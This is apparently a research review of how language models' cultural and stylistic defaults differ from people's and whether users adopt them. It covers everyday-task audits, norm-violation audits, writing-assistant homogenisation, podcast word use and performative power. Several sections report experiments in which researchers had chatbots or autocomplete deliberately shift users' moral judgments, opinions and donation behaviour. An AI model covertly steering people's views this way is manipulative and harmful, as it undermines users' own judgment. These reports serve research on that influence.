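| Copyedit a note containing Pittsburgh words such as "yinz" | 76% kept the regional words | Llama 3.1 kept them 6% of the time; Gemini and Claude never did; the other three kept them at least 70% of the time |
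| Standardise a list of dates in mixed formats | 70% put the month first, as is usual in the US | Llama 3.1 and Gemini did so even more often; GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude preferred the day first |
| Choose ten songs for a road trip | Favoured recent songs | Favoured older songs |
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market or $45 at a chain store | 76% chose the market | Claude always chose the market; the others did so at most 5% of the time |
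| Make an email more professional when it ends with a quotation from the Quran | 46% kept the quotation | Gemini never kept it; Claude did 27% of the time; the others always or almost always did |

All six models differed significantly from people on 21 of the 30 tasks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each matched people on four tasks, Gemini on three, GPT-4o on two, Llama 3.1 on one and Claude on none. Only GPT-3.5 matched people on the regional words. Only GPT-4o mixed strong and weak students when dividing a class into study groups, as most people did.

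These counts include both cases where the models always gave the most popular human answer and cases where they went against the majority. The trip to Boston is the first kind. So is the choice of where to buy batteries, where 70% of people, and every model every time, paid extra to use a shop that did not sell customers' data. The 60/40 example explains these cases. It does not explain the second kind, such as Gemini and Claude always removing words that three-quarters of people would keep.

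The wording of the request may explain part of this, since the researchers asked for a copyedit "to reflect proper grammar", which a model could reasonably read as a request for standard English. Published text has also usually been edited, so a model that learns from it will see fewer regional words than people use informally. The date task has a similar weakness. The list began with two dates that put the day first, and some models may have followed that format.

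The comparison has other limits. Nobody spent real money, and the participants may have guessed that some of the questions were about ethics. They also disagreed considerably, so no single answer would have suited them all. Rewording the requests rarely changed the models' answers, and although reordering the options in multiple-choice tasks often did, no order made the answers resemble people's.

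### Do the defaults come from the West?

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews audits from 2022 to 2024 which found that models' values were closest to those of the United States and Protestant, English-speaking countries. Models also answer questions about Western countries more accurately than those about other regions. Dhingra attributes part of this to training text, which over-represents places where more people use the internet.

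The everyday tasks show that the pattern is not uniform. When asked for a paragraph about a successful country, each model chose an Asian country at least 57% of the time, compared with 47% of people. More than half of the Americans advised a Spanish speaker to learn English next, but no model ever did. A model's answers to a values survey may be a poor predictor of which language it will recommend.

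*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) checked whether chatbots' replies broke norms drawn from an existing collection covering many countries. In Sudan, for instance, guests should arrive on time out of respect for the host's preparations, while in Chile it is acceptable to come slightly late to a social gathering. For each norm, the researchers generated 40 prompts, half of which named the country. One AI judge picked the norms relevant to each prompt, and another decided whether the chatbot's reply broke them.

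The audit counted two kinds of breach. In the first, the chatbot misled the user about how to treat other people or encouraged the user to break a norm. In the second, the chatbot itself broke a norm of conversation, for example by being impolite.

| Model | Norms between people: country unnamed | Norms between people: country named | Norms of conversation: country unnamed | Norms of conversation: country named |
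|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models broke fewer norms from Western countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden than from Eastern ones such as China and South Korea. This agrees with the older audits, but the exact rates are uncertain because Cheng and colleagues had not checked the AI judges against human experts. They describe the test as a demonstration. Some prompts also encouraged the chatbot to break a norm, so violations may be less common in ordinary conversations.

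### Does naming the culture help?

Naming the country made a clear difference in only one of the six comparisons, where Gemini's rate fell from 22% to 16%. Claude's rate rose slightly. Some breaches in the unnamed condition are hard to call errors, because a chatbot cannot follow Sudanese etiquette for a user who has not mentioned Sudan. The rates for named countries are therefore better evidence of a problem.

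Arunasalam and colleagues asked models to add a tip to a restaurant bill. Naming the United States raised the tips slightly, but every model still tipped well below the usual 20%. Naming Japan lowered the tips slightly rather than eliminating them, although tipping is considered rude there.

Dierking and colleagues separate two problems that could produce such results. A model has a collapsed default if it nearly always takes one side when nobody specifies a perspective. It has lost steerability if it also fails to take the other side when told to. A chatbot that suggests a meat dish by default but switches once it learns the user is vegan has only the first problem.

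To see how the two problems develop, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions in which two cultural values conflict, such as individualism and collectivism, and rewarded only one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out. At first the models could still take the other side when instructed to, but they lost this ability as training went on.

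Most of the failures looked like recognition errors rather than disobedience, as the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the other value. When the researchers gave the final versions of Llama 3.1 some practice at recognising both sides, their ability to follow instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while their defaults mostly stayed the same. A developer could therefore keep a strong default and still let users override it.

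Because this training was deliberately one-sided and commercial models learn from many goals at once, the experiment shows what can happen, not how steerable a commercial chatbot is. The instructions also described the value and told the model to answer by it, which is more explicit than naming a country. A user who writes "we're in Japan" leaves the model to recall that people there do not tip and to apply this to the bill. Telling it "don't add a tip" should be more reliable, but only users who already know the custom can do that.

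### What multiple-choice audits can predict

Many audits of cultural values use survey questions with fixed answers. These are easy to score, and researchers can reuse ones that people in many countries have already answered. Such questions predict the direction of a model's behaviour better than its extent. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on multiple-choice questions showed the same default when they answered in their own words. Steerability declined later in free answers than in multiple-choice ones. Some versions that would no longer choose the opposing option could still argue for it, so a multiple-choice audit would have underestimated what they could do.

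Reordering the options also affects models' answers, so an audit that uses only one order may measure a preference for the first option. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which models' accuracy on fixed tests poorly predicted how well the models worked with people in conversation.

Audits that use everyday tasks and open conversations are closer to real use, but researchers still wrote the prompts. Arunasalam and colleagues suggest studying logs of real conversations for moments when users correct an assistant's choice. These logs could show which defaults bother people, though they wouldn't reveal changes that nobody notices.

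### From suggestion to refusal

The consequences of a default depend on what the software does with it. The five steps below run from weakest to strongest.

| Step | What the software does | Example | What a person must do to depart from the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Offers an option | A chatbot recommends the train to Boston | Ignore it |
| Correction | Changes the person's text | A copyedit replaces "yinz" | Notice the change and undo it |
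| Warning | Flags the departure | A tone check marks an email with no greeting | Accept the flag, and perhaps explain it |
| Score | Gives the departure a lower mark | An essay grader marks down unusual phrasing | Accept the lower mark |
| Refusal | Blocks the departure | A website rejects a name | Change the name or go without the service |

Enforcement normally begins with the warning, because from that step on, departing from a convention has a drawback even for someone who knows exactly what they want. Suggestions can still influence people, and the next section considers whether people adopt what models suggest. Correction counts as enforcement if the software automatically changes every message and sends it, but not if the writer asked for the edit and can reverse it.

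The new Model Spec mostly keeps to the weaker steps. In one example, which Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Such advice is close to a warning, but it does the user little harm if nobody else sees it. A version that reported to managers, like the tone check, would do more harm, and it might flag too much because language models tend to predict more disapproval than people do.

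One of the everyday tasks shows how a model's default could lead to someone being refused a service. Arunasalam and colleagues asked each model to write a short program that decides whether a name is valid. They ran the programs on ten names, including some with accents and some with three parts. No model's programs accepted all ten on average. Llama 2's accepted 6.9 and GPT-4o's accepted 4.6. The programs ran only in the study, but a website that used one would turn people away, with no model or member of staff involved at that point to make an exception.

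These audits tested models directly and did not examine the software that employers and schools use for hiring and grading, where enforcement might be stronger. Two of the everyday tasks were close to hiring, however. When the models chose five achievements for introducing a businessperson, they never included volunteering or other activities outside work, although 68% of people included at least one. But when they summarised a marketing applicant's CV, most models mentioned the applicant's volunteering more often than people did. Even if the software gave no score, a recruiter who read only the summary would depend on what the model included.

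AI scoring is better documented in AI development, where language models and models trained on ratings score other models' answers. Dhingra cites 2025 research finding that the models used to score answers during training gave lower scores to African American English. These scores rate text rather than people, but a model that learns from them will write less like some of its users.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites evidence that AI judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. A school that marked essays with such a judge could penalise pupils for unusual but good writing. The paper's results suggest that making a model's writing less predictable would not solve this, because post-training makes the writing more predictable but hardly changes what the model prefers as a judge. The school would therefore have to test the model's marking separately from its writing.

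### Uniform for safety, varied for custom

Developers can have good reason to want uniform behaviour. A chatbot that refuses to help build a weapon 99 times out of 100 is not safe enough, and a patient should not be told a different maximum dose each time they ask. In Dhingra's framework, the value of variation depends on the task. Safety and factual accuracy call for consistency, while creative work and the representation of different groups call for variety. An answer about managing severe chronic pain should be consistent about dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments.

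The distinction is sound, and OpenAI's document draws a similar one. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document's rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. But the same training produces both kinds of behaviour. The scoring models that penalised African American English, for example, were meant to make answers safer.

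Dierking and colleagues propose a way to separate the two. A developer specifies how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers, and training raises the ratings of its answers while penalising the model for straying from that mix. In a preliminary test on one small model, in two settings, the method pushed the model towards one side of a rewarded value and brought its answers on another value closer to the chosen mix. The developer still has to choose the mix, and two values can conflict in the same answer.

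People don't always want a mix of choices that matches the population, either. Arunasalam and colleagues point out that if 60% of people would buy the greener product, an assistant should find out what each user prefers rather than buy it for them with a probability of 60%. In their tests the models rarely asked, and only GPT-4o and Gemini sometimes checked how much the user wanted to tip or which kinds of shares interested them. Taking a few seconds to answer a question is reasonable for a restaurant tip but would soon become tiresome for every sign-off and date format.

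## Whether people adopt a language model's defaults

When an assistant adds a sign-off to an email without asking, the user can delete it. If most users leave it, the assistant's default ends up in their emails. The default might also affect what they write and say without the assistant, and what they expect of other people. Only a change in expectations could turn it into a social norm, since people follow social norms partly because they believe others expect them to. For that to happen, people have to move from thinking "this is common" to thinking "this is right", or at least "other people think this is right".

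### From "common" to "approved of"

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues measured this inference in six studies with 2,671 people (*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, 2024). Participants read short stories about behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. In the five main studies, they rated each behaviour on 100-point scales and answered some trivia questions. They then reread the stories with the added detail that either 80% or 20% of the people in the story were doing it, and rated the behaviours again.

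The table shows how far the ratings moved, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a change of 0.2 small and a change of 0.8 large.

| Rating | After hearing that 80% do it | After hearing that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| Other people think it is moral | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| I think it is moral | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
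| I would do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People who learned that a behaviour was common became much more likely to think that others approved of it, a belief Bicchieri calls a normative expectation. Their own moral views and plans hardly changed, so a norm could take hold in a group whose members don't privately believe in it.

The pooled figures cover only behaviour that people tend to view negatively, because ratings of more admirable behaviour were already near the top of the scale. This may be why the 20% figure had less effect, since few people would be surprised to hear that cheating is rare. The inference was also somewhat stronger for conventions, such as keeping quiet in a library, than for harmful acts such as theft, and most of a language model's defaults concern conventions.

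Children are more likely than adults to treat what a group usually does as what its members should do. University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be* describes an experiment about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for a Hibble to play with the toys that Glerks usually played with. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share it. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, children justify these judgments with phrases like "that's not allowed". *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports a similar experiment in mainland China. The adults' tolerance fits with Deutchman and colleagues' results, because the adults in those studies mainly changed their minds about what other people approve of.

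Tworek and Cimpian suggest in *The Role of Biases in Explanation* why people infer that common practices are good. Based on five studies with 629 children and adults, they argue that people tend to explain a regularity by the nature of the things involved. Someone who thinks people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful will readily conclude that giving roses is good. This kind of explanation hides the fact that a convention could have been different.

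Even children do not always change their own standards. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children watched a slideshow about an unfamiliar neighbourhood, worked out how helpful its residents were, and adapted their behaviour to fit in, but their views of how people ought to behave stayed the same.

Deutchman and colleagues told participants in their studies how common a behaviour was. An assistant that fills in "Hi Anna" gives the user no such information. The user would first have to infer from the suggestion what people usually write, and the studies do not test whether users do that.

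### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on writing assistants and culture. The participants, 60 Indians and 58 Americans, had all lived in their own country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants from each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on.

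The assistant supplied about 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted texts and 42% in the Americans'. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Its first suggestion for a public figure was never the one an Indian participant went on to write about.

The researchers used software to represent the meaning of each text as a list of 3,072 numbers, and compared the lists using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it. Texts from the same country also became more alike.

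This measure cannot show who moved towards whom, so the researchers also compared assisted texts from one country with unassisted texts from the other. The assistant brought Indians' writing closer to Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small. The tests also overstate the certainty of these effects, because they treat every pair of texts as a separate observation although each text appears in dozens of pairs.

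The emails provide better evidence of a change in style, since they don't mention dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. A simple program trained to guess the country was right about 83% of the time for unassisted emails and 60% for assisted ones. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the convergence, because the assistant reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

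Some of the content changed too. One Indian participant without the assistant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while assisted texts about the festival tended to mention gifts and family gatherings. Three of the 36 Indians with the assistant chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without it did. The share who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same with the assistant (14%) as without it (12.5%). The groups were small, so these choices are only weak evidence that people's stated preferences shifted.

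Both groups wrote faster with the assistant, but Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they edited suggestions in more of their texts. The default therefore served some users better than others.

About half of each assisted text came from the same model, so some convergence was almost inevitable. Participants did not write anything afterwards without the assistant. The experiment therefore shows that people accepted a model's habits in their text, but not that they adopted those habits themselves.

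### Similar stories and similar ideas

Experiments on creative work have repeatedly found that AI help improves individual pieces but makes the collection less varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, although the stories were more similar to one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, while all of the ideas from people working alone were unique.

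Diversity falls partly because the model's own ideas are similar to one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found less variety among ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 than among people's. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that collective diversity declined as more people worked with one AI agent, even though their work improved and took less effort. Giving people more varied agents and letting them interact with the AI in smaller steps helped preserve diversity.

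People's reasons for writing also affect whether they adopt a model's defaults. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran one trial in which 200 people wrote short stories and another in which 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. They randomly gave half of each group access to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. They offered half of the participants a bonus for standing out from the others, and the rest a bonus for meeting a written standard of quality.

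The chatbot's complete drafts were very similar, and many of its stories began with the words "I woke up". Most participants with access asked for at least one complete draft, but they rarely submitted it unchanged, and their edits restored much of the missing variety. Those rewarded for originality copied less of the chatbot's text and produced more varied work than those rewarded for quality, though this difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. Their work was still less varied than that of people who wrote alone. Participants with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more similar work.

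Schools and employers more often reward work for meeting a quality standard than for being original. If these results carry over, convergence will be greater in institutions that grade against a fixed standard, and some of it will come from their own incentives rather than from the model.

Some assistants can make people's ideas more diverse rather than less. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), this happened after a language model asked people questions about their initial ideas. When the model offered suggestions instead, the effect on diversity depended on the task.

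*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites previous research in which the similarity persisted after people lost access to the AI. As in the earlier model of drifting styles, such persistence would suggest changed habits rather than enforcement.

### Opinions and moral judgments

Assistants can also influence what people think about the subjects they write about. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people whose autocomplete favoured one side of a public issue. A survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

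In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to change people's moral judgments. Fifty-three participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants discussed other acts with a second chatbot that avoided moral questions.

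| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| No moral discussion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to move when people rate the same thing twice. Among the acts in the last row, high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose could have cancelled each other out. Teng and colleagues say that additional checks ruled out this tendency as the explanation, but the test would have been cleaner if the chatbot had sometimes argued away from the middle.

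Participants also rated how severely the person in each story should be punished, which is the measure most relevant to enforcement. The chatbot's effect on these ratings was small and inconsistent, which suggests that people can come to see an act as worse without wanting it punished much more severely. An overall shift just after the conversation had disappeared two weeks later, although by then people whom the chatbot had urged to be stricter did favour more punishment.

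Two other experiments found similar influence. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI-written character descriptions strengthened or weakened people's gender stereotypes, depending on how the researchers had slanted the descriptions. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found changes in people's opinions and in how they discussed them. It suggests that people who talked to a consistently agreeable chatbot picked up its habit of expressing agreement, but leaves open whether they would do the same in later conversations with people.

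In all these experiments, the researchers gave the AI a slant. The results show that a slanted AI can influence people, but an ordinary assistant that tidies up an email isn't designed to persuade anyone, and its effect on opinions could be much smaller.

### What people think others approve of

The most direct test of norm change would measure whether using an assistant alters what people believe others approve of. Such experiments appear scarce. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 29 people talked with five AI agents about donating to a children's charity. The agents' profiles matched some participants' age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, and differed from those of others.

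Participants with similar agents reported a stronger norm of giving, including stronger approval of it within the group, and felt more pressure to give. Their average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, while the average in the other group rose from $0.16 to $0.38, an increase that was not quite statistically significant. One participant wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

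Social norms work that way too, except that the "others" here were AI agents. The questions about norms concerned the group in the chat, so the answers may describe the agents rather than what participants expected of other people. The study also had no comparison group without agents, and the agents used arguments designed to persuade. It shows that people can feel social pressure from AI agents, which is different from picking up a norm from an assistant's defaults.

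*Tailored to you* (2026) asked people before and after several weeks of chatbot use what they considered acceptable. By the end they were more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI systems or seeking friendship and care from chatbots. Approval of asking chatbots for advice rose only slightly. Personalising the chatbot did not strengthen any of these changes, and it slightly reduced approval of seeking advice. The answers describe participants' own standards, not their beliefs about other people's. Because the increases come from comparing the same people before and after, other events during those weeks may have contributed.

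### "Delve" on podcasts

Records of public language cover years, much longer than the minutes or weeks an experiment lasts. These records are useful here because early versions of ChatGPT used certain words conspicuously often, above all "delve". The word spread quickly through scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But an author can paste "delve" into an abstract without adopting the word, so researchers turned to unscripted speech.

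Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous conversation. The revised version of their paper, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, covers podcasts up to April 2026. To identify the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written and looked for words that became more frequent.

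They then estimated how often speakers would have used each word if ChatGPT had never come out. They used a method called synthetic control, which compares the word with a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The weights are those that made the mix follow the word's popularity most closely before the release. Suppose that an equal mix of two ordinary words tracked "delve" for six years before the release. If those words now appear in 3% and 2% of episodes, the expected figure for "delve" is 2.5%. If "delve" actually appears in 3.6%, its use is 44% above expectation.

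The real gap for science and technology podcasts also averaged 44% over months 13 to 18 after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The table compares that period with the last six months of data.

| Podcasts | "Delve", months 13–18 | "Delve", last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

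Sports podcasts showed a slight decline in the earlier period. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their stand-ins, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study, found a similar pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, comparing episodes from before and after 2022. Use of 20 words associated with AI rose by roughly 23% on average, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. The change varied widely from word to word, and "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to Yakura and colleagues' figure, but this increase was not significant because it amounts to only about 15 extra uses in 11 million words.

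### Copying, fashion and changed topics

These increases could have causes other than people absorbing ChatGPT's vocabulary. Some speakers may have read from AI-written notes. Yakura and colleagues' classifier was about 90% accurate, so it will have left some scripted speech in the data. Anderson and colleagues could not remove every advertisement or prepared question.

An existing fashion for these words is harder to rule out. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of them were already becoming more popular before 2022, and that ChatGPT may have amplified a trend it had learned from people. Synthetic control partly addresses this, because the stand-in has to match the earlier trend. Yakura and colleagues also repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date. Use of the words typical of ChatGPT did not accelerate after any of those dates, which is good evidence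 that something changed around the time of the release.

The topics people discussed also changed. "Align" became more common in the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, perhaps because people were discussing whether AI systems share human values. "Prompt" and "GPU" rose in the larger collection for similar reasons. The increased use of "meticulous" is hard to explain this way.

Yakura and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The researchers chose the words at random, so existing trends in word use cannot explain the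 difference. But the game gave players a reason to repeat a word that had just worked, and the effect might fade within a day.

Together, the podcasts and the game make it likely that ChatGPT changed how some people speak. The change is small and involves rare words. The podcast data cannot show which speakers had used ChatGPT and which had picked up the words from other people.

### What a ban or an outage could add

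A sudden loss of access to a language model could help researchers tell whether people have adopted its wording or only paste it in. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023, and there are occasional shorter outages. Wording that people only paste in should disappear from their new writing as soon as access ends, while wording they have adopted should remain. Researchers could compare writers who lost access with similar writers elsewhere to account for fashions and news that affected both groups.

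The method suits precisely dated text, such as emails or forum posts. Scientific abstracts are less suitable because authors may write them months before publication. Some users would get around a ban or switch to another model, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. An outage of a few hours would probably be too short to change how people speak.

Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would measure only what people wrote or said. Somebody who keeps using "delve" during an outage may like the word or may believe that editors expect it, and researchers would have to ask them to find out which.

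### Avoiding the model's style

The later decline in the use of "delve" shows that people do not simply absorb whatever a model produces. Anderson and colleagues report that its frequency in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, dropped from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. They suggest that the word may now carry a stigma because readers associate it with AI. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it after the media discussed it as a sign of AI writing.

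People may also have used "delve" less because they were still copying the models. OpenAI's later models use the word much less and tend to remove it when they edit a text. They also use it less than people do, so either explanation could account for its fall below the expected level in speech. The timing fits both explanations too, because the decline began around mid-2024, when OpenAI made a newer model free and public awareness of the word was growing. Researchers could help to separate the explanations by comparing how much publicity "boast" and "showcase" each received with how far newer models had dropped them.

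If the stigma is real, some writers could lose credibility for following a model's defaults. Yakura and colleagues note that language models help non-native speakers write formal English, but that readers may take words typical of the models as a sign of low skill or careless use of AI.

### Which signs of hardening have appeared?

The experiments provide good evidence that text becomes less varied when people write it with AI help, but the speech records don't provide good evidence of the same change in speech. A rise in "meticulous" adds to some speakers' vocabulary, and Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words that ChatGPT rarely uses, so speech could have become more varied even as it came to contain more of the model's words.

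None of these studies measured whether people allow fewer exceptions, such as whether someone who has used an email assistant for a year becomes less forgiving of a message with no greeting. The punishment ratings in Teng and colleagues' study come closest, and they hardly changed, even though the chatbot was meant to shift people's judgments.

There is also no direct evidence that people penalize those who depart from a model's defaults. The possible stigma around "delve" would be a penalty for following them, and so far researchers have inferred it from word counts rather than from how readers treat writers who use the word.

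## How to test whether a practice has hardened

To find out whether a practice has hardened, researchers need several tests, covering how people behave and what they expect and tolerate. They also need to know how much the system changed behaviour, and computer scientists have defined a measure for this.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its system:

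P = the maximum, over all changes f in F, of (1/|U|) × the sum over people u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the group of people, and |U| is the number of people in it.
- F is the set of changes the firm could make at a given moment, and f is one of them.
- z(u) is what person u does under the current system, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm made change f.
- dist is a measure of how far apart those two behaviours are.
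- E takes an average over chance, because people do not act the same way every time.

Suppose the behaviour is the share of a person's emails that have no greeting, and the supplier of an email assistant could make either of two changes. Dropping the greeting from its suggestions would raise everybody's share by 20 percentage points. Making the suggestions more formal would raise the share by 10 points for half the staff and lower it by 10 points for the rest. The average distances are 20 and 10 points, so the supplier's performative power is 20 points, the larger of the two. The second change has an effect of 10 points because distance ignores direction, but it would not show up in the firm's overall share, which stays the same.

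Testing even one change gives an investigator a lower bound on the firm's power. The investigator has to choose the people, the behaviour and the set of possible changes, but does not need to know how the system works or what the firm wants from it. The choice of behaviour matters because a firm could have great power over greetings and none over whether colleagues are kind to each other.

Competition can reduce this power. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, two firms with interchangeable services have no performative power, because people leave whichever firm demands more of them. But if the firms act together, their power adds up. Something similar could happen without any agreement if every email assistant suggested "Hi", because switching assistants would not give users a different default.

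Performative power measures change of any kind, so it cannot show by itself that a practice has hardened. A system could have high performative power because it made people's writing more varied, or because it made a suggestion that everybody was happy to accept.

### Moving a search result down one place

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Their example was a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The EU Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page.

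The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly chose between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for users to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed. The analysis used 45,625 of them, leaving out each person's first four days in case people behaved differently at the start.

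On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a loss of 44% of its clicks. It lost more than half of its clicks when the extension moved it down two places. The largest loss, 66%, came when the extension moved it down one place and the page also showed advertisements and shopping boxes. This figure is less certain because it comes from the 3.2% of clicks made on pages where Google would have shown a shopping box.

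Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Click data would therefore have seemed to confirm almost any order, which is what performative stability means in practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers. Google's first choice still attracted more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there, so its order was not arbitrary.

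A firm's power also depends on how much of people's activity passes through its system. The researchers imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those arriving when the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page diverts about 53% of that 70%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. An email assistant that strongly affects greetings but drafts only a tenth of a company's mail would change the company's habits much less.

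The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. The method also assumes that the arrangement of results in one search does not affect how people respond to the next. This assumption is reasonable for small changes to search results, but it would fail for a social norm, which exists because people respond to what they have seen others do.

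### Recording the practice before launch

We can apply the same approach to the firm with the email assistant, starting before the software arrives. Suppose 30% of internal messages over six months have no greeting. Six months of data are better than one month because they show whether the practice was already changing.

The firm should also record how the 30% of messages without a greeting divides among its staff. If everybody leaves out the greeting in three messages out of ten, people are already making exceptions to suit the occasion, and a later fall to 12% would mean they were making fewer. If three people in ten never write a greeting, the firm has two customs side by side, and the same fall would mean fewer people were leaving greetings out altogether.

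Measuring only variation in wording can also mislead. Like the stories of post-trained language models, messages written with an assistant might vary in wording while making the same three points.

The software may have an influence even if the figure stays the same. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) points out that a model may suggest exactly what people would have written anyway. Frequencies then don't change, even though the software now does some of what people did to keep the practice going. Only a record of which greetings came from the assistant would reveal this.

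### Withholding the assistant from half the staff

The firm now gives the assistant to a random half of its staff, all of whom use it. Six months later, 12% of these users' messages have no greeting, compared with 27% of messages from the other half. Because the firm assigned the assistant at random, the 15-point difference is a fair estimate of its effect. Comparing users' messages before and after would have given an estimate of 18 points, which is too high because the share without a greeting also fell by 3 points among staff who didn't have the assistant.

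If each group has 100 people and their individual shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 8 to 22 points. An analyst who treated the 10,000 messages as independent observations would get an interval of 13.5 to 16.5 points, which is too narrow because fifty messages from one person mostly reflect the same habits.

The assistant may also affect the withheld group, whose members receive mail from colleagues who use it and may start greeting people in return. The firm could check by leaving a few offices entirely without the assistant. If those offices stay at 30%, the 3-point fall probably came from colleagues, and the assistant's full effect on its users is closer to 18 points. If they also fall to 27%, something else changed everywhere, and 15 is the better estimate. A fall that spreads to people without the assistant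 would be interesting because conventions and norms spread from person to person in this way.

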